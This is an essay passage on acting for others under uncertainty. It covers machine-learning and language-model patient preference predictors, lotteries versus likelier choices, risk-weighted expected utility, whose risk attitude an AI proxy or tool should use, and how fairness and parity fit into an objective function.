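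In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues built the first such predictor to use machine learning, with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data a hospital is likely to hold, and a third on richer information about what each person cared about. Each model predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The most accurate was right 70.6 per cent of the time, and all three did better than the participants' own partners. The comparison is fair because the partners answered the same question about the same people, but it covers only one decision.

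Critics object that even an accurate demographic prediction fails to respect the patient. A refused the kidney for her own reasons, not because women of her age and religion tend to refuse. The data may also reflect something other than preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such orders could count a patient's distrust of doctors as a wish for every possible treatment.

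### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and several co-authors answered the first objection in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor. Developers would fine-tune a large language model on things the patient wrote, said or chose, such as emails, blog posts, health records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here so that its next-word predictions shift towards what this patient would write. The model would then predict the patient's choice, perhaps with reasons. Earp and colleagues imagine it pointing to a 1990 email in which a man called John said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. They had not finished a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in 2026.

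Tests of language models on related tasks have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in features such as expected survival and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, the model predicted 20 others with about 70 per cent accuracy. After seeing only five, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. In a later poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team say it remains unclear whether such results would hold for patients whose preferences differ from one another, as real patients' do.

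In a harder test, described in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's own choices between kidney patients and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network, fitted separately to the same 20 choices for each person, was right 82 per cent of the time, so the choices did contain a pattern that the language models failed to pick up from examples in a prompt. In a consumer-choice study within *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models imitating particular people correctly predicted under 60 per cent of those people's individual choices.

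NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports a better result from a team in Singapore, with 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. Given the stroke study, though, it would help to know how often the most common answer alone would have been right.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better models would not solve the problem. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family should read them directly, with their date and context, because fine-tuning discards the difference between a considered remark and a joke. If the records contain no such statements, the model will generate what people in general tend to say, in the patient's style, and the family may mistake this for the patient's view. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the records and present the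 relevant passages word for word.

This is convincing for A, whose friends can report what she said. It is weaker when the evidence is a pattern across many choices. None of the 20 kidney choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?* shows by itself what the person would do in the next case, yet together they predict it quite well, and a relative reading through them might not see how. But Marchegiani is right that a fluent answer with no evidence to support it is dangerous, and a family in an intensive care unit could hardly detect one.

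Starke (2024) and Ralf Jox objected that a language model may produce arguments both for and against prolonging the same life, and does not understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that a family can respect Grandpa's refusal of treatment without knowing why he refuses. They also stress that relatives should use the prediction alongside other information, which relatives seem to want too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how to use them. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families might be obliged to follow a very accurate predictor, which would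 prevent them from deciding by best interests at all.

The most promising use of a personalised predictor may be before the patient falls ill. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that it could draft an advance directive, a document stating which treatments the person would want, which that person could then correct and approve. The family would follow the directive instead of guessing.

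### Why the likelier choice beats a matching lottery

Suppose that A had never mentioned religion, and the best available evidence gives a probability of 0.6 that she would refuse the kidney. It may seem more faithful to her to draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance of refusing and a 40 per cent chance of accepting. But if her daughter simply refuses, she does what A would have done 60 per cent of the time. With the lottery, she matches A only when both the draw and A come out as "refuse", or both as "accept":

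0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The lottery does worse because it sometimes picks the less likely answer over the likelier one, without any new information about A. This holds for every probability except 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the two answers are equally likely, so the lottery does no worse, and at 0 or 1 the answer is already certain.

However, the daughter should aim to match A's choice as often as possible only if both mistakes are equally bad. Wrongly accepting would give A an operation she did not want, while wrongly refusing might deprive her of ten years of life. If wrongly refusing is twice as bad, refusing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and accepting has one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the daughter should accept, even though A would more likely have refused. The daughter should use A's own weights if she can discover them, which raises the question of whose attitude to risk should count.

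### Many principals who disagree

Imagine a hundred patients in A's position, of whom 60 would refuse and 40 would accept, with no way to tell them apart. Refusing for all of them matches what 60 would choose. Drawing lots separately for each patient, with a 60% chance of refusing, matches the choices of 52 on average: 36 of those who would refuse and 16 of those who would accept. Someone who did not know how they would feel once ill would prefer the first policy. If the 40 mostly share a religion or a medical history, the agent should ask about that and predict separately for patients who have it and those who don't.

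A weighted lottery is easier to justify when a hundred people are the joint principals for a single decision, and 60 are known to want one result and 40 the other. Going with the majority satisfies 60 people, while a weighted lottery satisfies 52 on average but gives the minority a 40 per cent chance of getting their way. That could be fair even though it satisfies eight fewer people on average, especially if the same 40 people would otherwise lose every vote. A lottery has no such merit when the agent is guessing what one person wants, because it only makes the guess less accurate.

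With three or more options, a group may have no preference to infer. Suppose a third patient, C, also needs the kidney, and the hospital's committee has three members. One ranks the patients A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Even if the coordinator knew every member's ranking, she couldn't tell whom the committee would choose unless she also knew the order in which it would vote on the patients.

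### Whether there is a fixed preference to find

Everything so far assumes that A, or each committee member, has a stable preference that an agent can get right or wrong. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in interviews with 20 members of the American public, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants imagined themselves on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should matter, and then chose between two patients at a time, explaining their reasons.

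All of them faced one pair in which the first patient had a dependant and would gain ten years of life from the transplant, while the second had no dependants and would gain twenty. Twelve chose the first patient and eight the second. The pair came from earlier work by Boerstler and colleagues, who found that many people changed their answer when they saw the same case again later, and that they did so more often when the case was harder.

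The interviews suggest why. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether something mattered while explaining their judgements. One first said that a patient's working hours after the operation should not count, then found that they seemed to count as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information. Most thought they were weighting different facts but could not say what the weights were. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the participants were facing an unfamiliar problem for the first time. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of seriously ill patients made unpredictable changes to their preferences about end-of-life care.

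If someone changes their mind for a reason, their later view probably represents them better, and an agent should try to infer what they would think after reflection. But this inference takes the agent further from anything the person has said, and makes it easier for the agent to attribute its own opinions to them.

If A's preferences switch back and forth for no reason, the probability of 0.6 describes those preferences, not the agent's ignorance. A would refuse the kidney on six days out of ten. Her answer on one day would then match her answer on another only 52 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as the lottery, while a predictor that always said "refuse" would match it 60 per cent of the time. It would be odd to conclude that someone using the predictor knows A's mind better than she does. A has little settled preference on this point, so her daughter can decide by A's best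 interests without overruling her.

A coordinator who studies the committee's past decisions faces the same problem. If the committee has favoured patients with children in six cases out of ten, it may have a subtle policy, or its members may have been undecided each time. She should not base a rule on this record until a committee member confirms that such a policy exists.

### When not to follow an inferred preference

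An inferred preference has no more authority than an explicit instruction would have had. The committee has no right to order the coordinator to give A the kidney on the ground that A's family paid for a new wing, so she may not do it because she infers that the committee would want it. Similarly, if the committee's past decisions show that it regularly passes over patients with foreign names, and B has one, she may predict that it would choose A. Even if the prediction is very accurate, following it would wrong B, whose claim is as strong as A's, and would carry out the committee's bias without any member having to put the order in writing.

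The committee might also disown the pattern if it saw it. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed suspected that being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped an AI system would be more objective. A model trained on their choices would reproduce the bias they hoped to avoid. When a principal's past choices conflict with standards they sincerely hold, the standards are usually the better guide to what they would want. But B's complaint would stand even if the committee's members sincerely defended the pattern, and the coordinator must not follow it even then.

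A's refusal of the kidney is different because the burden falls on her. Some choices fall between these cases because they wrong nobody in particular but are still ugly. Suppose A's daughter also manages her property, and knows that A would give a painting to her nephew and not her niece, because the niece married a man of another race. The niece has no claim to the painting, in Broome's sense, and A could have given it away herself. However, *Annotated Dissertation Chapter Outline* treats acting on someone's behalf as a joint venture, for which both people may have to answer. The daughter cannot shed her responsibility by doing exactly what A would want. She may refuse to make the gift and leave the painting on the wall, but she isn't entitled to give it to the niece, since that would put her own preference in place of A's.

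The outline suggests that a trustee should ask what she and the beneficiary would have agreed on if they had negotiated in good faith. For example, if the committee knew that the coordinator would not reject B over a foreign name, it might settle for a coin toss. The outcome of an imagined negotiation is even harder to predict than a simple preference, and an agent can too easily imagine the other side conceding. A coordinator who can telephone the committee should tell it what she will not do and ask what it wants done instead.

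## Whose attitude to risk should count

Suppose A's daughter knows exactly what her mother valued but still has to choose between two treatments for her, neither of which A's religion forbids. With the first, A will certainly lose two years of life. With the second, she has a 10 per cent chance of losing 18 years and will otherwise lose none. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses this choice in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), and stipulates that the patient values every year of life equally.

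The average loss from the second treatment is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, which is less than two. Someone who cares only about the average would choose it. But someone who dreads losing 18 years could reasonably accept the certain loss of two, even if they value each year just as much and agree about the probabilities. The two differ in their attitude to risk, the weight they give to worse and better possible results. The daughter needs to know whether to use A's attitude, her own or some other.

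### Putting a number on caution

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, sets out a theory that gives risk attitudes a place of their own, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the worst possible outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as. It then adds each improvement on that outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. If the outcomes run from the worst, o₁, to the best, oₙ, the formula is

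REU = u(o₁) + r(p₂)[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

Here u is the utility of an outcome, p₂ is the probability of getting o₂ or something better, and so on. The risk function r turns these probabilities into weights. It must be 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it must never fall as the probability rises.

For A's gamble, the worst outcome is −18, and there is a 0.9 probability of an improvement of 18. If r(p) = p, the weight is just the probability, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility:

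−18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8

A more cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of any improvement that isn't certain:

−18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42

The certain loss scores −2 for both people, so the first gambles and the second refuses. Even a slightly cautious person will refuse if the weight they give the improvement is below 16/18, or about 0.89.

Economists can also represent caution without a risk function, by assuming that each extra year or dollar adds less utility than the last. But this cannot explain the choices Maurice Allais described in 1953. As Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) explain in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per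 cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Buchak's formula allows both preferences. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, and r(p) = p². In the first choice, the certain $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99. In the second, the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the chance of $1 million scores 0.012.

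### The patient's own attitude

Thoma distinguishes three positions on which risk attitude a decider should use when choosing for someone else. On the first, she may use any reasonable attitude, including her own. On the second, she must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, for every patient. On the third, she must use the patient's attitude where she knows it, which extends substituted judgement from what the patient valued to the risks the patient would have taken to get it.

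Buchak thinks people already believe they must follow a patient's attitude to risk when they know it. According to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients?*, Nicholas Makins argues that doctors should consider their patients' risk attitudes as well as their preferences about outcomes. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, Zhou (2026) says deference is the only appropriate response to a known attitude, and applies this to regulating AI used in therapy.

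One argument for deferring to a person's attitude to risk is that it partly determines which gambles are good for them. If so, the certain loss is in the interest of a cautious patient and the gamble is in the interest of a risk-neutral one, even though both value years of life in the same way. The other is that respect for autonomy covers how people pursue their aims as well as the aims themselves.

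Thoma thinks that both arguments depend on what a risk attitude is. Suppose A is cautious, but her daughter chooses the gamble and it succeeds, so that A loses no years. If A minded being exposed to the danger in itself, she has still missed out on something she valued, and every reason for respecting her values applies to this one too. The philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley understand risk attitudes as desires of this kind, about chances. If A's caution was only a strategy for keeping as many years as she could, as Buchak understands it, then A got everything she wanted.

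In that case, deference is harder to defend. Thoma compares such a risk attitude to the habit of a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for him has no duty to respect this habit. A risk attitude could matter more, as part of someone's character or as something like a resolution. But people do not always want their agents to share their character. A timid person, for example, may be glad to have a bold lawyer.

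The lettuce comparison is least convincing in a case like A's. Both lettuces serve the shopper equally well, whereas A could lose 18 years, and she would make this choice herself if she were awake. If she once told her daughter that she would never take such a gamble, her daughter has reason to respect that refusal, whatever the psychology behind it. The daughter has less reason to defer if she knows only that A was careful with money, because people may be cautious about one thing and bold about another.

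### Extra caution on someone else's behalf

The philosopher Luc Bovens argues in *Concerns for the poorly off in ordering risky prospects* (2015) that the decider may be more cautious than the patient, even when the patient is fully informed and ideally rational. The decider can say that she cannot let something so bad happen on her watch.

Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, illustrates the idea with births. A 2016 study by Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found that mothers who were not doctors had more unscheduled caesareans than mothers who were. Bovens suggests that an obstetrician carries out the wishes of a mother who is a doctor, but decides for other mothers and plays it safer. In his simplified model, attempting a vaginal birth has a 2/3 chance of the best outcome, worth 1, and a 1/3 chance of the worst, worth 0. A caesarean is certain to be worth slightly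 less than 2/3, because recovery takes longer. A neutral mother would just prefer the vaginal birth. At a moderate level of caution, Bovens's formula takes the average of the square roots of the outcomes and squares it:

(2/3 × √1 + 1/3 × √0)² = 0.44

An obstetrician who is this cautious would perform the caesarean.

The study gives this explanation little support. Bovens acknowledges that the difference between mothers who were doctors and other mothers disappeared in hospitals that paid obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that money was the reason. He also points out that obstetricians may know less about the risk attitudes of mothers who are not doctors.

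Thoma raises a different problem. If the obstetrician is cautious because a death would haunt her, she is partly choosing for her own sake. Bovens must therefore mean that whoever makes the decision may choose which attitude to risk to apply. But then it is unclear why she may be more cautious than the patient and not bolder.

In one case, parents must choose between town and country before they know whether their child will be disabled or healthy, which are equally likely. For a disabled child, the town is worth 0.1 and the country 0. For a healthy child, the town is worth 0.8 and the country 1. The country is better on average, by 0.5 to 0.45. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve reject extra caution here and think the parents of a single child should choose the country. Bovens thinks they may choose the town. He argues that if they moved to the country and the child turned out to be disabled,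 the child could complain that they should have given that possibility more weight.

When a child is too young to have a risk attitude, the parents have no better answer to this complaint than the average. A's daughter may have a better answer. If A would have gambled, her daughter can truthfully tell her that she took the risk A would have taken. She could not say this if she had overruled A out of caution and A had lost two years as a result.

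### When nobody knows the patient's attitude

Buchak illustrates her rule for deciders who do not know the patient's attitude to risk with an acquaintance who has a sore shoulder. The cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance.

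Her Risk Principle tells the decider to use the patient's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable one. "Reasonable" excludes attitudes like that of someone who never leaves the house for fear of a car accident. If the most cautious reasonable attitude is r(p) = p², a daughter who knows nothing about A's attitude should accept the certain loss of two years unless the gamble's chance of losing 18 years is below about 5.7 per cent. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble if that chance were below about 11 per cent.

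Buchak treats other unknown preferences differently. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance without knowing whether he likes chocolate or vanilla may as well choose the flavour most people like. But if most people would take the heat and a sizeable minority would not, Buchak thinks the majority's view is not a strong enough reason to risk it.

Buchak bases this difference on what the decider could say to the patient afterwards. Whatever the decider chooses, the patient may end up in a situation where the other option would have been better, and can ask why the decider did not choose it. Buchak thinks that the worse the patient's situation, the stronger the answer has to be. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor reply to someone in intense pain. But even a patient who does fairly well is owed some answer, so the decider should not consider only the worst case.

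A bold patient could still object to this rule. If he would have chosen heat and has a spasm, the cautious choice has denied him relief. Buchak has to reply that his complaint is weaker because he is only in moderate pain. This reply works for the shoulder, where the safe option is tolerable, but not for cases where the safe option is dreadful. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that a decider may sometimes take a risk for someone even though it lowers the expected result, and that this is easiest to justify when all the options are bad. As Thoma reports the argument, the gamble must offer a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. A cautious choice that ruled out such a life would be hard to defend to the patient. Julian Jonker, by contrast, thinks vulnerability gives deciders especially strong reasons for caution.

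Buchak also describes a risk attitude as a way of being fair to a person's possible future selves, where caution favours the selves who do badly. Thoma asks why this should justify caution only when the patient's attitude is unknown, since a patient known to be bold also has possible selves who do badly. In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among many. She proposed a general form for principles of risk-taking that covers both known and unknown attitudes, and several ways to fill it in.

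The 2017 paper already uses this connection to argue about distribution, by considering what people would choose for their society if they did not know which position they would occupy. If everyone must use the cautious default, they will give extra weight to the people who do worst. Suppose one policy gives 20 per cent of people a life worth 1, 50 per cent a life worth 4, 29 per cent a life worth 6 and 1 per cent a life worth 7, while another gives everyone a life worth 4. The unequal policy has a slightly higher average, 4.01. But with r(p) = p², it scores only 3.10 against 4 for the equal policy, so cautious choosers would prefer equal lives.

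Some philosophers have extended the default to people who do not yet exist. They conclude that it makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because humanity's survival carries serious risks. Mogensen objects to this extension in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

### What people do when they choose for others

Psychologists have tested whether people are more cautious for others than for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. The difference varied with the kind of decision and how the experimenters described it. A smaller analysis by Pavel Atanasov, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), covered 28 effects from 18 studies and found that people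 were slightly more cautious for others, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 where people could lose something and close to zero where they could only gain.

According to Thoma, Polman and Wu's review, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to what they chose for them. Depending on the setting, people were more cautious or bolder when choosing for others. Ignorance of the other person's attitude to risk does not explain the gap between prediction and choice, because someone trying to defer would at least follow her best guess.

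Thoma observes that people regularly fail in their duty if deciders must defer or must all use one attitude, but not if any reasonable attitude is acceptable. This is a weak argument for giving deciders that freedom, because surrogates also make many mistakes about what patients want, and nobody concludes that patients' wishes don't matter. The findings do suggest that a daughter who wants to follow A's attitude should write down what A would choose before considering what she herself would choose for A.

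### When everyone's preference is sure to turn out worse

If a hospital should defer to a single patient, it seems that it should also defer to a group of patients who all prefer one programme to another. But when the patients have different attitudes to risk, following this rule can commit the hospital to a programme that is certain to turn out worse overall.

Suppose a hospital has two patients who value years of life equally. One is cautious, with r(p) = p², and the other is neutral. It must choose a programme for both before it knows which of two equally common strains of a disease they have. These are the years each would gain:

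| Programme | Strain 1 | Strain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Cautious patient 8, neutral patient 20 | Cautious patient 8, neutral patient 0 |
| Second | Cautious patient 21, neutral patient 9 | Cautious patient 1, neutral patient 9 |

The first programme gives the cautious patient 8 years for certain, while the second is worth only 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 to her. The neutral patient expects 10 years from the first and gets 9 from the second. Both patients therefore prefer the first.

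But with strain 1, the first programme produces gains of 20 and 8 years, and the second produces 21 and 9. With strain 2, the first produces 8 and 0, and the second produces 9 and 1. Whichever strain it is, the second programme gives one more year to whoever gains most and one more to whoever gains least. The gap between the two people is the same under both programmes, so the hospital cannot defend the first as more equal.

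Thoma credits Simon Blessenohl and others with proving that conflicts of this kind are hard to avoid. The hospital could stop deferring and apply one risk attitude to everybody. The patients would then no longer appear to agree on the first programme, because treating both as neutral would make the cautious patient count as better off with the second, and treating both as cautious would do the same for the neutral patient. Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat use a related result to support applying a single attitude, either neutral or cautious, at least sometimes. They accept that a duty to defer to known attitudes could undermine their argument.

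A defender of deference could reply that the second programme is better only for someone who does not care which patient gets which result. The patients do care, and both would ask for the first. This reply is good if the hospital is acting as their agent, but weaker if it is spending public money, because it is then also responsible for the total result.

Public bodies often apply a single attitude to risk without discussing it. Health economists count quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. They often set these weights by asking people about outcomes that are certain, and then average across the possible outcomes according to their probability. This treats every patient as risk-neutral. Tobey Scharding has proposed that public risks should instead be acceptable to someone with the population's average risk attitude.

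### One user or many copies

The question of whose attitude to risk should count takes another form when the agent is artificial. Thoma calls it the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. The agent might stand in for the user or whoever would otherwise have made the decision, or it might stand in for the designers and regulators who control thousands of copies at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. If a designer must settle a hundred such cases in advance, however, always choosing the first accident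 saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

The same reasoning applies to A's treatments. If an agent makes 100,000 independent choices like the daughter's, the certain loss costs 200,000 life-years in total. The gamble costs 180,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,700:

18 × √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1,708

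The gamble would do worse only if the total were nearly 12 standard deviations above its average. From the designer's point of view, caution would almost certainly waste about 20,000 years of life.

Thoma points out that the usual way of building artificial agents already favours the designer. Engineers write an objective function and make the system maximise its average, so the system is risk-neutral about whatever the function measures. A cautious user cannot change this unless the system has a setting for risk.

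There is a good case for following the user's attitude to risk. People reasonably disagree about risk, and a company or government that imposes one attitude takes a side when it could have let them choose. Users are also closer to the harm, since they decide to switch the system on, may watch the accident happen and have to live with the memory. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a choice that they did not control and that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cases. Applying risk neutrality to everyone does not improve any single user's odds, because the cases are independent. The designer therefore cannot justify it to cautious users as coordination that benefits them all, as might be possible for a driving style that prevents traffic jams.

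On the other hand, designers decide for every copy of the car, and they could treat each car's decision as separate only by ignoring consequences they know about. Whether a particular user's car is ever in an emergency is also largely luck, which is a reason to hold designers responsible rather than users.

The two examples differ in who bears the risk. In the rescue, the cautious party is the coordinator, who will survive either way. A victim who did not know which of the four they were would have a 1/4 chance of rescue if the team went to the first accident and a 3/8 chance if it went to the second. Since the only outcomes are life and death, even a very cautious person would want the better chance. The victims' interests therefore support the designer.

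With the treatments, the cautious patients bear the risk. Under the gamble, about 10,000 people each lose 18 years so that about 90,000 others can keep two years each. The total loss is smaller, but those who lose 18 years get nothing back from those who lose none. Someone who shares Taurek's doubts about adding up different people's losses will not accept the smaller total as a reason to overrule the cautious patients. Even someone who accepts it needs to explain why those patients should take a risk they would refuse.

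### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Thoma's three positions to AI agents that act for users with little supervision. They compare two models of these agents, the proxy and the off-the-shelf tool. A proxy represents its user and should reproduce the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good results, and its developers set its risk attitude or keep it within narrow limits.

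In one example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and each has about a 50 per cent chance of getting in. Nate would try his luck, and Kate would book the mediocre one. A proxy would make the same choice for each of them. A risk-neutral tool would send both to the fashionable restaurant, exposing Kate to a risk of being turned away that she would not have chosen to take.

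Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is most plausible for representatives, such as a lawyer or an assistant who writes emails in the user's name. Other people attribute a representative's actions to the client, so a reckless email misrepresents a careful user. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare tools to doctors and travel agents, who serve their clients without speaking for them, and leave open which attitude to risk a tool should have.

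Investment shows why a user might prefer the tool. If Kate chooses the safest option every time, she will very probably retire with less money than if she had accepted some risk. She may be just as cautious about being poor in old age, and an agent cannot defer to both attitudes. The gains and losses from her many investments all fall on her and largely cancel out, whereas the results for 100,000 patients fall on different people. This gives Kate a reason of her own to let the agent take more risk with each investment than she would.

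A proxy also needs to know its user's attitude to risk, which is difficult to measure. In a test by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, participants choose ten times between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10 to 100 per cent over the ten choices. A risk-neutral person picks the safer gamble four times and then switches, while a cautious person switches later. Across versions of the test, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were cautious, 13 to 29 per cent were neutral and 6 to 15 per cent sought risk.

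Such tests show that caution is common, but Clatterbuck and colleagues find that the more detailed results vary with the person, the method and the setting. They also warn that hypothetical choices do not predict real ones. An agent that learned Kate's attitude from small imaginary bets could therefore be badly wrong about her pension. It would do better to ask her about the pension itself. If it can't ask, its designer could follow Thoma's suggestion for serving users whose attitudes are unknown, and adopt Buchak's cautious default.

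Both models limit the risks a user can take. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to copy an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit and cuts across lanes. The owner's tolerance for risk may be a reason to let the car risk making him late, but pedestrians have not agreed to the risks he would accept.

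## What a single objective function leaves out

After choosing an attitude to risk, a designer still has to write the objective function. Suppose the hospital gives the coordinator's job to a program that maximises expected utility. Critics argue that it would fail to account for the fairness of a procedure, options that are on a par, and disagreement among the people it serves.

### A coin toss that adds nothing

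Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, rejected Harsanyi's assumption that a society should choose as an expected-utility maximiser does. *Fairness and risk attitudes* sets out Diamond's example as a table with two states of the world. For the kidney, the states are the two ways a coin can land:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
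| Toss the coin | A gets the kidney | B gets the kidney |
| Give it to A | A gets the kidney | A gets the kidney |

On heads, both policies give the kidney to A. On tails, the toss gives it to B instead, which is equally good by assumption. The toss is therefore no better than giving the kidney to A, whichever way the coin lands, so its average value cannot be higher. Diamond still thought the toss was better, because it gives B a "fair shake".

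Whatever the numbers, a lottery can tie with the best direct choice but cannot beat it, because its value is an average of two numbers, which is never greater than the larger one.

Broome replies that the table leaves unfairness out of the outcomes. If the coordinator just picks A, the outcome includes an unfairness to B that would be absent if A won a fair draw. Suppose each transplant is worth 9 and the unfairness subtracts 1. Giving the kidney straight to A then scores 8 and tossing a coin scores 9, so a program that maximises expected utility will toss the coin.

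Broome's reply also explains why the program should toss only once. Suppose the coin lands heads, so A wins. A program that ignores the past faces the same choice as before. If tossing was better than giving A the kidney before the toss, it still is, so the program will keep tossing and never give the kidney to anyone. If the outcome includes the fact that A has won a fair draw, giving A the kidney now scores 9 and the program can stop.

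A designer who adds a penalty for unfairness to the objective function has to decide how large it is, and medical facts don't determine that. If A's transplant were worth 10 and B's 8, a coin toss would have an expected value of 9. The program would then toss a coin if the penalty for giving A the kidney outright were more than 1, and otherwise give it to A. The choice therefore depends on a judgment about fairness that the designer makes and the objective function only encodes.

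Redescribing outcomes can also make almost any behaviour look like maximising. A coordinator who tosses coins only on Tuesdays could say that a kidney given on a Tuesday is a different outcome from one given on another day. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out the coordinator's distinction, but somebody has to judge which preferences are rational before calculating which option is best.

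*Fairness and risk attitudes* also asks whether anyone can redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. Standard versions of the theory let the chooser attach any outcome to any state, so they include a policy under which A wins a fair draw whichever way the coin lands. That policy is impossible, because a draw that A is certain to win isn't fair.

Finally, Broome treats the unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. This view is open to Henning's objection to counting chances as benefits, because B could then have reason to prefer a fair lottery to a slightly better chance of survival without one. The designer could avoid the objection by treating unfairness as bad but not bad for anyone, but the objective function would then measure something besides how well people fare.

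### Neither better nor equal

Most pairs of patients are less alike than A and B. Suppose D would gain 20 years from a kidney and has waited one year, while E would gain 12 years and has waited six. The hospital's committee knows all this and thinks that neither has the better case. New test results then show that D would gain an extra month. This improves D's case, but the committee still doesn't think it is better than E's. If the two cases had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so they were on a par rather than equal.

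This is the small-improvement argument. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) takes it from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In her example, a diner is choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to the diner. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet.

No objective function can represent this. The program ranks D first if D's number is higher than E's, and E first if it is lower. If the numbers are the same, the extra month puts D ahead. Chang told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that she thinks the mistake is to assume that values behave like lengths and weights (*Ruth Chang*, 2026).

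Some philosophers reply that one option is better and the chooser doesn't know which. Chang answers that a diner choosing between two desserts knows better than anyone else how they taste to her. That is convincing for desserts but less so for kidneys, because a committee has no such authority over whose claim is stronger and may be bad at detecting small differences.

The designer needs to know which explanation is right, because the program can average over possible answers only if one of them is correct. If the committee is only unsure how much a year of waiting should count, the program can take that average, and one month could then decide the outcome.

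### A bonus in one of two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asks how someone with gaps like these in their preferences should choose under uncertainty. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, uses holidays as the example. A traveller has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either would not change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in the larger of two closed boxes and which goes in the smaller, then adds $20 to the larger box.

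| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
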